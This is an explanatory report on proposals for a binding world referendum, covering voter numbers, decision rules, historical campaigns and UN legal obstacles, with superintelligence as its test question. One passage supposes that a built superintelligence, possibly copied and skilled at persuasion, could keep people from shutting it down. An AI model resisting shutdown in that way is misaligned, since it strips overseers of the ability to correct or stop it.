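# World Referendums: Proposals for a Planetary Vote and Whether One Could Work

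## What is a world referendum, and what would make it binding?

A world referendum is a single vote on one question, open to every adult in every country. People have proposed one since at least 1908, but nobody has ever held one. In the strong form of the proposal, the result would bind governments. Collecting billions of votes would be a very large administrative job, but much of the difficulty is in getting some 195 governments to act on the result, which is a problem of law and power that a bigger budget would not solve.

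### How a referendum differs from an election, a petition and a poll

A referendum is a direct vote on a proposal by the electorate, meaning everyone with the right to vote on the question. In an election, voters choose representatives, who then decide hundreds of matters that were never put to the voters. Even if a party wins by a landslide, we can infer little about what its supporters think of any one item in its programme.

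A petition counts only supporters, so even ten million signatures don't show how many people would have signed an opposing petition. In a consultation, a government invites comments and reads those sent by people with the time and interest to write. Officials may rightly give one good argument more weight than a thousand identical letters, because a consultation gathers reasons and has no winning side.

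An opinion survey is a serious alternative to a world referendum. A properly random sample of 10,000 adults would estimate the worldwide share of yes answers to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a vote. Drawing such a sample is hard, but far easier than polling everyone. So if the aim is only to learn what humanity thinks, a world referendum is a wasteful way to do it. But a vote would give the result more legitimacy, because everyone would have a right to take part, which a survey doesn't offer, and an equal share in the outcome. The losers would also have had the same chance as the winners.

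### Binding and advisory votes

A vote is binding if some authority has a legal duty to carry out its result. Ireland holds binding votes whenever parliament wants to change the constitution. In March 2024 the government put to voters two amendments that parliament had already passed, one on the definition of the family and one on care in the home. Voters rejected both by wide margins, and the constitution stayed as it was because it can't legally be amended without a referendum.

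An advisory vote measures public opinion but leaves the decision to someone else. Sweden held one in 1955 on whether to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, and about 83% voted to stay on the left. Parliament approved the switch anyway in 1963, and it took effect in 1967. The British vote of 2016 on leaving the European Union was also legally advisory, but ministers had promised to carry out the result, and Parliament went along with it. An advisory world vote might therefore influence only the governments that had promised to respect it.

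The fullest written standard for referendums in Europe is the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). The Venice Commission, the Council's panel of constitutional lawyers, drew it up for national, regional and local votes. It includes a type of referendum between binding and advisory, in which the result obliges the executive to put a draft before parliament, but parliament may reject it. This type could matter for a world vote, since a state can accept a duty to propose a law much more easily than a duty to pass one. The commission wants the constitution or a law to state clearly what effect the result of any referendum has. It also says that the government or the legislature should at least recommend a course of action, even after a purely advisory vote.

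### How many people would vote

The standard population figures come from the UN Population Division, whose 2024 edition is still current. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN projection for 1 July 2026, which is 8.30 billion people, 5.64 billion of them 20 or older. The number aged 18 or 19 has to be estimated, because the projection uses five-year age groups. About two fifths of the 666 million people aged 15 to 19, or some 267 million, should be 18 or 19. Adding them brings the electorate to roughly 5.9 billion, or 71% of the world's population. A blog post that uses the same UN edition, *how many children under 5 worldwide* (2024), gives 2,413 million under-18s in a population of 8,162 million for 2024. That leaves 5.75 billion adults, which is consistent with the estimate for 2026.

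The voting age in a world referendum would not have to be 18. The Council of Europe asks only that people gain the vote no later than the age of majority. Lowering the voting age to 16 would add about 270 million voters.

Any age limit also shifts weight between countries. Japan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have similar populations, 122 million and 116 million in Visic's table, but 11% of Japanese are under 15, against 46% of Congolese. If only people aged 15 and over could vote, Japan would have about 109 million eligible voters and Congo about 63 million. "One person, one vote" with an age limit would therefore favour ageing countries over young ones, and young countries might object to that on a question about the distant future.

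India's 2024 parliamentary election was the largest vote any single country has held (Outlook India, *Lok Sabha Elections 2024 Creates World Record With 64.64 Crore Voters*; a crore is ten million). The Election Commission of India's *Atlas 2024* (2025) lists 979.8 million electors and 646.4 million votes, a turnout of about 66%. A world referendum would need a roll six times as long, and the same turnout would produce some 3.9 billion ballots.

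### Four rules for deciding who has won

The same ballots can pass a proposal under one rule and defeat it under another. Suppose 4 billion of the world's 5.9 billion adults cast valid votes, a turnout of 68%.

| Rule | What a yes needs | Illustration with 4 billion valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the valid votes | 2,000,000,001 yes votes are enough |
| Supermajority | A set share above one half, here two thirds | 2.6 billion yes votes fail; the bar is about 2.67 billion |
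| Double majority | A majority of voters and a majority of units, here countries | 2.4 billion yes votes fail if yes leads in only 90 of 195 countries |
| Turnout quorum | A minimum share of the electorate must vote, here 70% | The result is void even if all 4 billion vote yes |

Amending Australia's constitution requires a double majority, meaning more than half of all votes nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. Turnout quorums are common in Europe, but the Council of Europe advises against them, chiefly because opponents can win by staying at home. Some places instead set an approval quorum, which requires a minimum share of all registered voters to vote yes (a quarter in Taiwan).

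A majority can be measured as a share of voters, of all adults or of everyone alive. In the example, a simple majority is 2 billion people, which is half of those who voted but only about 34% of adults and 24% of living humans. For yes voters to outnumber everyone else alive, children included, about 70% of all adults would have to vote yes. Someone who says that "a majority of humanity" approved a proposal could mean any of these very different levels of support.

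### What any binding vote needs

A binding vote needs five things: an authority to call it, a question, a list of eligible voters, a trusted count, and someone with a duty to act on the result. The state already provides most of these for a national referendum, but a world referendum would have to create each one or borrow it from an existing institution.

Under the Council of Europe's standards, a referendum can be held only if the constitution, or a statute that conforms to it, provides for one. Some constitutions require a referendum for certain decisions, while others let a president, a minority in parliament or a fixed number of signatories trigger one. The standards also call for at least a year between any change to the basic rules and the first vote under them, so that a government cannot rewrite the rules for a vote it is about to hold. There is no world constitution to set such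 rules. A treaty is the obvious substitute, but it would bind only the states that join it.

The question must be clear and must not suggest an answer. An impartial body should check the wording in advance, and voters should be able to answer yes, no or leave the ballot blank. A single question should not combine unrelated matters, because a voter may favour one and oppose another. Voters also need balanced information from both sides, which the Council of Europe says should be available in every official language and in the languages of national minorities. That can mean a handful of translations in one country, but a world referendum that followed the rule literally would need thousands, and each translation could bias the question.

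The electoral roll lists everyone entitled to vote, once each. European practice calls for a permanent or constantly updated register that is open to public inspection, with a procedure for people to correct mistakes. It also lets a country restrict the vote to its own citizens. Nobody would be a foreigner on a world roll, so it would include stateless people and migrants who have no vote where they live. Prisoners are a harder case because states differ in which of them can vote. European standards allow a state to take the vote from people convicted of serious crimes, by express decision of a court. A world vote would need one rule for all countries, or would have to accept that people convicted of the same offence could vote in some countries but not in others.

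A trusted count is one that the losing side has reason to accept. The Council of Europe's Venice Commission recommends an impartial organiser, observers from both camps at the voting and the counting, and a check that the number of ballots in the box matches the number of people who voted. It also recommends an appeal body with the power to annul the result and order a new vote. In a very large referendum, if fraud in one region could have changed the overall outcome, the organisers can repeat the vote there alone, but both campaigns would then spend all their money in that region. The commission therefore urges caution about partial reruns, though the alternative in a world referendum is to repeat the vote for all 5.9 billion voters.

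The last requirement is that governments have a duty to act on the result. An Irish government that ignored a referendum would soon face the Irish courts, but no court today can order every government on Earth to carry out a popular vote. The duty would have to fall on each government through its own laws, or on an international body with real power over governments. A vote that met the other four requirements but not this one would be advisory, which may still be worth having. A legal duty to act would achieve little without a sound voter roll and count, because nobody could say what the voters had decided.

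### The example question

The rest of this report uses the question "Should the building of superintelligence be permitted?" as its test case. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The question is short and can be answered yes or no. It also suits a world vote better than most questions, because building superintelligence in one country would affect people in others.

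The Council of Europe's classification would make this a question of principle, not a vote on a finished legal text. When voters approve a finished text in a binding referendum, it becomes law and the process is almost finished, but when they approve a principle, the law still has to be drafted. A yes would leave open who may build the system, under what safeguards, and who checks, while a no would leave open what counts as "building" and who inspects the data centres. The commission advises telling people before such a vote what the follow-up will be. That matters here because two people could both vote yes while picturing entirely different arrangements.

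The two answers also differ in whether voters can reverse them. European standards protect a binding result for a limited time, for instance until the end of the parliament's term, during which only another referendum may overturn it. The Council of Europe wants voters or parliament to be able to reconsider a text adopted by referendum, so that one vote does not fix the law indefinitely.

A vote against superintelligence fits this pattern. If voters refuse permission in 2030, voters in 2035 can still grant it, although some people may have died in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

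A yes vote may not be reversible. Voters can withdraw their permission until someone builds the system. After that, a second vote would concern a system that already exists, that its owners may have copied, and that is better than its opponents at planning, persuasion and the other skills needed to switch it off. People might then be unable to shut it down. If developers kept it under reliable control, people could still do so, though they would have to dismantle whatever they had come to run with it. Voters would have to decide before anyone knew which of these cases they were in.

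The difference also depends on the duty to act, because a no can be revisited only as long as somebody enforces it. If one government or company ignores the no and builds a superintelligence anyway, everyone else lives with a result that a yes might have produced, without having agreed to it.

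## Who has proposed a world vote, and how was each meant to work?

Seven proposals for a world vote, dating from 1908 to 2026, have little in common except their ambition. Only two collected a significant number of votes, and the Canadian peace campaigner Jim Stark led both.

### Arnoldson's declaration, 1908

Klas Pontus Arnoldson, a Swedish railway clerk who became a journalist and member of parliament, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1908. In his Nobel lecture, "World Referendum", he proposed that men and women sign a declaration. Its text, quoted in the Nobel Prize website's short profile *Klas Pontus Arnoldson*, begins "I, the undersigned, seek to achieve peace on earth". The signer also wishes for an end to all armed forces. A joint force of law and order would replace them, with each nation contributing in proportion to its population. The force would answer to a single supreme court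 for all peoples, and every state would have to bring its international disputes to that court and obey its rulings.

Including women was bold, since in 1908 they could vote in national elections in only a few countries, and not in Sweden. But the plan was closer to a petition than a referendum, because opponents had no way to vote no.

Arnoldson had some reason to think that collecting signatures could work. In 1888 he launched a popular petition asking the Swedish king to make arbitration agreements with other countries. He took the campaign to Norway in 1890, and the biography in Haberman's *Nobel Lectures* (1972) partly credits his speeches there for the arbitration resolution that the Norwegian parliament then passed. Both countries had a king or a parliament to receive the demand, but the 1908 declaration named nobody who had to respond to it. Any government that disarmed early would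 also have been defenceless until the joint force existed. No worldwide signing followed, and Europe was at war within six years.

### Operation Dismantle and the vote on disarmament

Stark and Peter Brown founded Operation Dismantle in 1977 to turn public opinion against the nuclear arms race. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Dismantle* estimates that the group had about 10,000 members and supporters, and describes a UN-sponsored world referendum on disarmament as one of the group's principal projects. The vote would have been advisory, meant to give governments a mandate strong enough to make them negotiate.

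In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly declared that mankind had to choose between disarmament and annihilation. Stark replied that if the choice belonged to mankind, mankind should be able to vote on it. In 1979 he spent three months in New York consulting 50 national delegations, and Operation Dismantle's *National Security in the Nuclear Age* (1981) presents those talks as proof that the plan would win well over the two-thirds majority it needed in the Assembly. But the UN had 152 members at the time, so even firm promises from all 50 delegations would have supplied only about half the votes required.

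The plan also needed a government to propose it, and Canada declined. Flora MacDonald, the external affairs minister, wrote that it would not be "appropriate", because holding referendums was not "Canadian practice". Canada had already held two nationwide votes, on prohibition in 1898 and on conscription in 1942. A parliamentary committee later also rejected the idea.

Operation Dismantle asked town councils to add a disarmament question to the ballot at their next municipal election. This was a shortcut, because the towns already had voter lists, polling stations and an election day. Ottawa agreed in December 1981. Its mayor, Marion Dewar, then wrote to 1,043 other Canadian mayors, according to Science for Peace's *City Referendum On Global Nuclear Disarmament* (1982). Toronto followed in January.

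Most towns used Operation Dismantle's wording. Voters were asked whether they supported "the goal of general disarmament" and would mandate their government "to negotiate and implement", with other governments, balanced steps to reach that goal as early as possible. Science for Peace, an association of Canadian academics, told its members that a large yes vote would mandate the government to back a global referendum. But the question did not mention a global referendum, so nobody could tell how many of the people who voted yes also wanted one.

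Some critics dismissed the campaign as "motherhood", meaning something no one could oppose. Carmela Allevato, a Vancouver lawyer who helped run it there, accepted the word. She said in the Pacific Tribune's *'Betrayal' protested* (1982) that most people did agree with disarmament, except for the governments of Canada and the United States. That is a good reply to a politician, but the critics had a point, because a negotiator can learn very little about what voters would give up from a question with no weapons, costs or dates in it. A later ballot wording, in the *Draft Resolution for the City of Port Coquitlam*, specified that disarmament would begin with a verifiable American and Soviet freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

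### Could a town vote on nuclear weapons?

In British Columbia the provincial government tried to stop the votes. Bill Vander Zalm, the minister of municipal affairs, said in June 1982 that disarmament was a federal matter and that citizens could sue councils for misusing town funds. The Pacific Tribune's *15 B.C. councils plan peace ballot* (1982) reported that some city solicitors also thought councils had no power to hold such votes under the province's Municipal Act. The Tribune was a Communist weekly that openly backed the campaign, so its descriptions of the opponents are somewhat less reliable.

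The councillors gave several reasons for treating disarmament as a local matter. Gordon Rye, an alderman in Kamloops, said that "preservation of the world is in everyone's jurisdiction". Marguerite Ford in Vancouver argued that nuclear war was a civic issue because it could destroy the entire region around the city. Jim Tonn, the mayor of Coquitlam, pointed out that a bylaw gave councils power over civil defence planning, and argued that finding out what residents thought about disarmament could count as planning. Coquitlam's council cancelled its vote anyway, and so did Prince George's, according to the Tribune's *'Yes' campaign underway in 18 B.C. municipalities* (1982).

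An official at the external affairs department in Ottawa wrote to the city of Richmond that a global referendum would only express an opinion, could not replace negotiating verifiable agreements, and might mislead the public. This pressure so annoyed the councillors that they voted unanimously to put the question on the ballot. North Shore News' *Citizens bypass referendum blockade* (1982) describes how a group of residents, including two doctors, printed ballots as newspaper advertisements in West Vancouver after the council there refused to hold the vote.

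On 17 November 1982, three days before polling day, Justice Patricia Proudfoot of the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected the minister's legal position and upheld the legality of the votes. Nineteen communities in the province voted, but the minister's warning had already kept some towns out before the ruling. In a letter to the mayor of Port Coquitlam, Stark (1983) complained that the ruling had come too late for other councils that had wanted to join.

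Solicitors in Ontario also feared that a peace question might invalidate the whole municipal election, until the attorney general, Roy McMurtry, told the legislature in June 1982 that it would not. In November, 78 Ontario municipalities voted 75.8% in favour, according to Operation Dismantle's figures in the Tribune's *Ontario and Sask. say yes to peace* (1982). Toronto voted 78.8% yes and Ottawa 76.6%, and Regina, in Saskatchewan, had already voted 73% yes. The Canadian Encyclopedia counts 195 municipal votes across the whole campaign, with 76.2% in favour.

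None of this bound the federal government, which later allowed the United States to test cruise missiles over Canada. In 1983 Stark called for a binding national referendum on the tests and on Canada's membership of NATO, the western military alliance. Pendergrast (1983) reported in *Group calls for referendum* that Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, held that only a general election fought mainly on NATO could show that most Canadians opposed the tests. Testing began in 1984. Operation Dismantle lost its case against the tests in Canada's Supreme Court in 1985 and disbanded in 1989 without having obtained a vote at the UN.

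### An online ballot for a world parliament

Stark's next plan began without any government. His organisation, Vote World Parliament, put a ballot on a website and invited every adult in the world to vote. The question was whether they would "support the creation of a directly-elected, representative and democratic world parliament" with authority to legislate on global issues. Any other website could host a small voting booth in one of 53 languages, translated by Google Translate. Vote World Parliament's *Website voting booths in 53 languages for global referendum on world democracy* required at least two billion votes, about half the adults then alive, with two thirds in favour. Stark maintained that a mandate of that size would itself be law.

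Stark's *World Democracy Through a Global Referendum* also describes a second stage, in which governments eventually pass a UN resolution, take over the voting and run it alongside their national elections, using official voter lists to limit fraud. In Vote World Parliament's *September 2010, Issue #31 of The WorldVoter* (2010), Caspar Davis, a Canadian world federalist, described the website as an online petition meant to build enough pressure to force governments to hold their own referendums. Described this way, the plan is more modest and more plausible, because a petition can succeed long before it reaches two billion names.

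The Key Publishing House, which published Stark's 2008 book, announced that Stark hoped to complete the referendum within a decade and expected to watch the parliament's opening session on television by 2018 (*Controversial New Book Lays Out Plan for Creation of Democratic World Government*, 2008). The organisation's newsletters printed a running tally.

| Date | Total votes | Votes per day since the previous date |
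|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2010 | 21,337 | |
| 16 September 2010 | 21,411 | 0.9 |
| 15 February 2011 | 21,663 | 1.7 |
| 13 January 2013 | 22,165 | 0.7 |

At the final rate, reaching two billion would have taken more than seven million years.

Nearly all the votes had arrived before the summer of 2010, so the project had stalled well before its organisers said so. In Vote World Parliament's *June 2010, Issue #28 of The WorldVoter* (2010), Ted Stalets, the incoming co-president, called finding more voters the project's biggest challenge. Vote World Parliament's *February 2010, Issue #24 of The WorldVoter* (2010) describes the volunteers' efforts, which included a chain-voting scheme in Brazil, a Facebook group and the promotion of a documentary film. A year later, an association of non-governmental organisations offered to send the press release to 50,000 members and subscribers, and Stalets predicted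 that daily votes would rise from a handful to hundreds or even thousands.

Stark resigned in June 2010 for personal, financial and health reasons, returned as co-president, and then stepped down again because of his health. Vote World Parliament's *January 2013, Issue #39 of The WorldVoter* (2013) was the newsletter's first issue in 22 months.

But a healthier and richer organisation would probably have stalled too, if somewhat later. The target was close to impossible because the world had only about two billion internet users at the start of 2011, and every one of them, children included, would have had to vote. No government had promised to act on the result, so people had little reason to take part or to urge their friends to. The organisers encrypted the site in 2011, which protected ballots on their way to the server but could not show that each one came from a different adult.

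The best comparison is with the disarmament campaign earlier in Stark's career. In Vote World Parliament's *February 2011, Issue #36 of The WorldVoter* (2011), he recalled that it had drawn millions of votes and cost the towns a couple of cents per voter. Those people were already at a polling station, while the website had to attract each voter separately. This seems to be why he now proposed going back to town councils and asking them to press for a UN resolution on a global referendum.

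The vote was also very one-sided, at about 95% yes throughout, because most people who sought out the website already liked the idea. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, later commissioned a survey in 101 countries and found 40% in favour, 27% against and 33% neutral. Without the neutral answers, that is about 60% yes. That would be a respectable lead in a referendum, but it is far below 95% and also below the 75% that Stark had expected.

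### Held's referendums for everyone affected

The British political theorist David Held was less interested in putting a single question to all of humanity than in the mismatch between those who make decisions and those who live with the results, which was his starting point in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). In a later paper, *Democracy and Globalization* (1997), he wrote that a local community's decisions can now have serious effects on the other side of the world. A national vote on such a matter leaves out many of the people it will hurt.

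Held proposed a system of democratic institutions above the state, which he called cosmopolitan democracy. It included stronger regional parliaments, a second chamber at the UN, courts with compulsory jurisdiction and transnational referendums. The referendums would settle disputed priorities, such as those for public spending, and who could vote would depend on how far the problem reached. People in countries that share a river might vote together on a dam, and the whole world would vote only on matters that affected everyone. The results would get their force from law that governments had already accepted, which is why much of the rest of his system would have to be in place first.

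It is difficult to decide who counts as affected. Suppose a dam would benefit 30 million people upstream and harm 20 million downstream, and everyone votes according to their interests. If both groups vote, they approve the dam by 30 million to 20 million. If only the people downstream vote, they reject it unanimously. Whoever chooses the electorate therefore decides the result. A world referendum avoids this difficulty by including everybody, but it gives people with nothing at stake the same vote as people who may lose their homes.

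In *Reformism on a Global Scale*, Roper (2019) objects to Held's whole programme on Marxist grounds, arguing that democracy cannot work effectively at the global level until socialism has replaced global capitalism. Large companies and investors can put heavy pressure on a government whatever its voters have chosen, and this can concern even people who reject socialism as the remedy. No region has adopted Held's referendums. Even the European Union, which has an elected parliament and a powerful court, has no procedure for a referendum across all its members.

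### A vote on the Paris climate agreement

In December 2015, while governments were negotiating a climate treaty in Paris, the campaign group Democracy International proposed putting the treaty to a binding global referendum. Heads of state would draft the agreement, and the world's people would then accept or reject it. Board member Erwin Mayer argued in the group's *Global referendum should follow UN Climate Treaty* (2015) that two decades of talks had failed because national and industrial interests had prevailed over the common interest. He thought a world vote could overcome those interests and decide how to share the world's resources fairly.

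The proposal was a press statement with almost no detail about how the vote would work. It named no organiser, voter list or threshold. Mayer conceded that many countries were not democratic and that including every citizen was a long way off. The statement also did not specify whether a worldwide yes would bind a country whose own voters had said no, which is the main thing a government would want to know about a "binding" vote.

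The question was also a problem. Democracy International wanted voters to decide on the fair distribution of the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming passes an agreed limit. But the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and does not divide up a budget. A yes vote would have approved that arrangement without settling the distribution. Governments ratified the agreement through their own procedures, and it took effect in November 2016 without a world vote.

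### A panel and a voting platform

The World Academy of Art and Science, an international network of scholars, held an online panel on global referendums in February 2021. The speakers soon turned from the referendum itself to a virtual platform that might help prepare for one, and they spent most of the discussion on it. They did not choose a question for the vote or an organiser to run it.

The panellists also disagreed about whether people should be able to delegate their votes, though Democracy Without Borders' *Panel explores a global referendum* (2021) records no argument over it. Liberato Bautista, who headed a conference of non-governmental organisations at the UN, wanted people to speak for themselves and opposed any voting by proxy. Mariana Todorova of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences presented a platform on which users can hand their votes to someone else, a practice known as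 liquid democracy. This lets busy people rely on the judgment of someone they trust, but it could leave a few celebrities holding millions of votes. It would also make a world referendum more like an election, since some voters would be choosing a person to decide for them.

Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, asked the panel whether a global referendum was supposed to be a symbolic expression of opinion or a way to make global law. In the meantime, he recommended that the UN create a World Citizens' Initiative, which would let people who gathered enough support put proposals on the UN's agenda. He also recommended that campaigners build their own platform to show how global direct democracy might work.

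His organisation was already beta-testing such a platform with the World Parliament Experiment, a Berlin association. On the Global Voting Platform, registered "world citizens" could start proposals, debate them and vote, or delegate their votes. The association's *Project Brief* (2020) listed resolutions before the UN Security Council as the first subjects. The votes would have no legal effect, and the brief described them as a symbolic counterweight to an unrepresentative body. A state-of-the-art identity check was to be added later, so early results could not have shown much about world opinion. A year after the brief, Bummel still described the platform as in development. The panel ended with talk of a working group that could start by identifying the next step.

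### Smith's treaty ballots with money attached

Of the recent proposals, *A Global Mandate, Direct Democracy, and Cooperative Funding as a New Model* (Smith, 2026) describes in the most detail how a world vote would work. Isabella Grace Smith, an undergraduate at James Madison University in Virginia, developed the article from an essay that won a student contest run by American world federalists.

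Under her scheme, citizens of the participating countries would receive each new treaty in digital form within 90 days of its completion, and would vote to ratify or reject it. A reformed "UN Electoral Commission" would run the platform and verify the count. The UN has no such commission, though it does have an office that assists with national elections. Solar-powered kiosks and mobile platforms would reach people without internet access. A treaty would pass if it won in a majority of the participating countries.

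Smith's main addition is a financial incentive for governments to comply, an advance on Arnoldson and Stark, who relied on moral pressure. A Global Resilience Fund, financed by carbon taxes and larger contributions from wealthy nations, would pay for disaster relief, climate recovery and rebuilding after wars. Countries could draw on it only if their voters had ratified a treaty and their governments then kept to it.

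But the incentive to vote yes is strongest for poor countries exposed to storms and floods. A rich country with high emissions would pay in much more than it could expect to get back, so it would lose little by rejecting the treaty and might save money by staying out. Smith does not explain how the fund would collect from states that never join. Her plan would probably reward cooperation among willing countries better than it would restrain the countries that worry the others.

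To address the fear that voters will reject good treaties, she proposes public forums, fact-checking and televised debates. She cites Denmark, France and Ireland as evidence that citizens can handle complex agreements. All three have voted down a European treaty at least once. This is consistent with her claim, since competent voters may well reject a treaty, but it may not reassure a government that has spent years negotiating one. No government has taken up the scheme, which was published only in the summer of 2026.

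### Opinion, ratification or a new authority

Bummel's question to the panel is a good way to sort the proposals, if one separates approving a treaty from creating a new institution.

| Purpose of the vote | Proposals | Who would have to act on a yes |
|---|---|---|
| To express opinion | Arnoldson, Operation Dismantle, Global Voting Platform | Existing governments, if they chose to |
| To ratify a treaty | Democracy International, Smith | States that had agreed beforehand to let voters ratify |
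| To found a new authority | Vote World Parliament | Whoever set up the parliament and gave it power over states |

Arnoldson is a borderline case. He wanted new authorities, a world court and a world police force, but his signatories only declared a wish for them. Held fits none of the rows because his referendums would settle disputes within existing institutions.

Private campaigners can organise a vote to express opinion without anyone's permission, which is probably why both proposals that collected votes began this way in practice, although Stark claimed more for his website. A ratification vote requires governments to give up the final decision on one treaty at a time, while a founding vote requires them to accept a lawmaker above themselves before they know what laws it will pass.

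## Why has no binding world referendum ever been held?

None of the campaigns from Arnoldson to Smith got far enough to face disputes over counting votes. Legal and political obstacles would have stopped them long before polling day.

### Nobody has the power to call one

The UN, with its 193 member states, is the obvious place to ask for a world vote. Article 10 of its Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to governments. In *Global Participatory Democracy through a UN World Citizens' Initiative*, Murphy and Organ (2023), two law scholars at the University of Liverpool, point out that the word "recommendation" is repeated in Articles 10 to 14. The Assembly could therefore recommend that every country vote on superintelligence on the same day, and it could publish the total, but a government that refused to open polling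 stations would break no rule.

Such a government could also cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which denies the UN any authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". An organiser could reply that superintelligence is not a domestic matter, since a system built in one country could harm people everywhere. This is a good argument for letting the UN discuss the subject, but a weaker one for letting it run a ballot inside a country that objects, because deciding who votes there, and on what, is among a state's most domestic matters.

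The UN has organised votes where governments agreed to them. In 1999 it held one in East Timor, where 78.5% of voters chose independence over autonomy within Indonesia. Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, had signed an agreement that allowed the vote. A world referendum would need the same consent from some 195 governments.

The Security Council has more power than the Assembly. Its decisions can bind every member, and Article 2(7)'s ban on intervening in domestic matters doesn't apply to its enforcement measures. But the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto that finding, even if an organiser persuades most of the Council that superintelligence threatens the peace.

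That leaves changing the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly, which is 129 states. Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. Any of the five can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. The last amendment took effect in 1973 and only enlarged the Economic and Social Council.

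Willing governments could instead write a separate treaty and hold the vote among themselves. Supporters of a landmine ban wrote their treaty outside the UN's usual disarmament talks in 1997. Most of the world's states joined it, but China, Russia and the United States never did.

### Some of the largest countries have no national referendums

Even a willing government would have to hold its part of the vote lawfully, and some countries have no law that provides for a national referendum. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, examined the laws of 205 countries and territories for *A statistical look back at referendums through the years* (2016) and found that about 80% allowed at least one kind of national referendum. The other 41 or so, including India, the United States, Belgium and Jordan, had no provision for any. Indonesia has none either, because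 its highest assembly revoked the decree on referendums in 1998, according to International IDEA's *Legal provisions for mandatory referendums at national level*. India, the United States and Indonesia together have about a quarter of the world's people.

A country can sometimes hold a national referendum without a standing law that provides for one. Belgium did so in 1950 and Norway in 1994, and neither has such a law. India or the United States might hold an advisory vote in a similar way, but they would almost certainly have to amend their constitutions to make the result binding. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

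Countries that have referendums may not allow the kind a binding world vote would need. Australia's constitution provides for them only as a way to amend the constitution. Italian voters can repeal an existing law but cannot write a new one. Kazakhstan's current law restricts foreign funding of referendum campaigns, and nearly all the money in a world campaign would be foreign. The same law ranks national law above international agreements, so a treaty might not be enough to make the result binding there.

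An organiser also couldn't get around reluctant leaders by collecting signatures. In most countries with referendums, the government or the legislature decides whether to hold one, and International IDEA found that votes triggered by citizens were much less common.

### Nobody would have to carry out the result

The result of a world referendum would have no legal rank in a national court, because judges apply their own country's constitution and laws. In Switzerland, by contrast, a popular initiative becomes part of the constitution as soon as voters approve it. No other institution can override it, and parliament cannot amend the constitution without another popular vote. In *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*, Egger and Magni-Berton (2026) consider a democracy direct when decisions by the people rank above decisions by their representatives.

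Governments could sign a treaty in advance that obliges them to obey the result, but governments can leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A government that had just lost a world vote on superintelligence could easily make the same claim.

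A ban on withdrawal would help only if someone could enforce it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Governments obey many international rulings, but a powerful state is least likely to obey one that affects its security, as a ruling on superintelligence certainly would.

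### Governments that expect to lose have no reason to take part

A government that joins a binding vote gives up a decision it now controls. Suppose it would gain G if the vote went its way, mainly because other countries would have to follow, and lose L if the vote went against it. If its chance of winning is p, joining makes sense only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. At even odds, the gain has to be larger than the loss, and if the chance of winning is one in ten, it has to be more than nine times as large.

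Governments would also have a good idea beforehand whether they would win, since a worldwide survey is cheap compared with a vote. The likely losers could drop out before polling day, leaving mostly countries whose governments already liked the expected answer, so the vote would restrain hardly anyone.

One important exception is a government that wants to build superintelligence but fears even more that a rival will build it first. It could reasonably prefer a worldwide no to an unrestricted race, even if it had hoped for a yes. But it would need some way to check that the rival was complying, because otherwise the result would restrain only the governments that chose to honor it.

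Rulers much prefer votes they expect to win. After seizing power, military governments held constitutional referendums in Gabon in 2024 and Guinea in 2025. Egger and Magni-Berton conclude that these votes entrenched military rule.

At the UN, governments have resisted proposals far milder than a binding vote. Before the Summit of the Future in September 2024, campaigners asked for several new ways for citizens to take part in the UN's work, and nearly 170 groups signed an open letter to the member states. The Pact for the Future, which the summit adopted, included none of the main proposals. The General Assembly had decided that governments would negotiate the text by consensus, so any government could block wording it disliked.

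In Democracy Without Borders' *The future must wait*, Andreas Bummel names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela among the strong opponents of wider participation. He reports that Germany's UN ambassador, who helped lead the negotiations, admitted that the consensus rule stood in the way of campaigners' more ambitious ideas. Bummel directs one of the groups that lost, so he has an interest in blaming the procedure. But he also criticises governments on his own side, which could use the rule as an excuse not to propose anything.

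At the last minute, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed an amendment. According to UN News' *Pact for the Future*, it called for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and for the primacy of deliberation between governments. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Bummel argues that the Assembly could also adopt his proposals by majority vote, and the Charter does allow that. However, many of the 143 were probably voting to save a text they had spent months negotiating, so their votes are little evidence of how they would vote on giving power to citizens.

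### Could a vote of humanity authorize itself?

Jim Stark's answer to all these obstacles was that a mandate from a world referendum "would not only trump all pre-existing law, but would itself become law", as he wrote in a book passage that Vote World Parliament reprinted in its newsletter in 2013. He called it the first "world law", which the people would make for themselves, whereas governments make international law, mostly for their own purposes. Raj Shekhar Chandola, a supporter quoted in the same newsletter, thought that two billion votes would give the result legal force "even if not one national government supports it".

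In *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), the French clergyman Emmanuel Sieyès distinguished two kinds of power. Parliaments, courts and ministries have constituted power, which they get from a constitution. The people have constituent power, the power to create a constitution. A parliament cannot limit the power that created it, so the people need not follow the old constitution when they replace it. If all of humanity is such a people, it doesn't need the UN's permission to vote.

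Mike Gravel, a former US senator from Alaska, made a similar argument for the United States alone. He wanted citizens to create a "Legislature of the People", through which they could pass laws and amend the constitution directly. Congress would have no part in creating it. A private organisation, Philadelphia II, would hold a national election on the plan. The plan would become law once the yes votes exceeded half of the votes cast in the latest presidential election. Gravel said this would take 70 to 80 million people.

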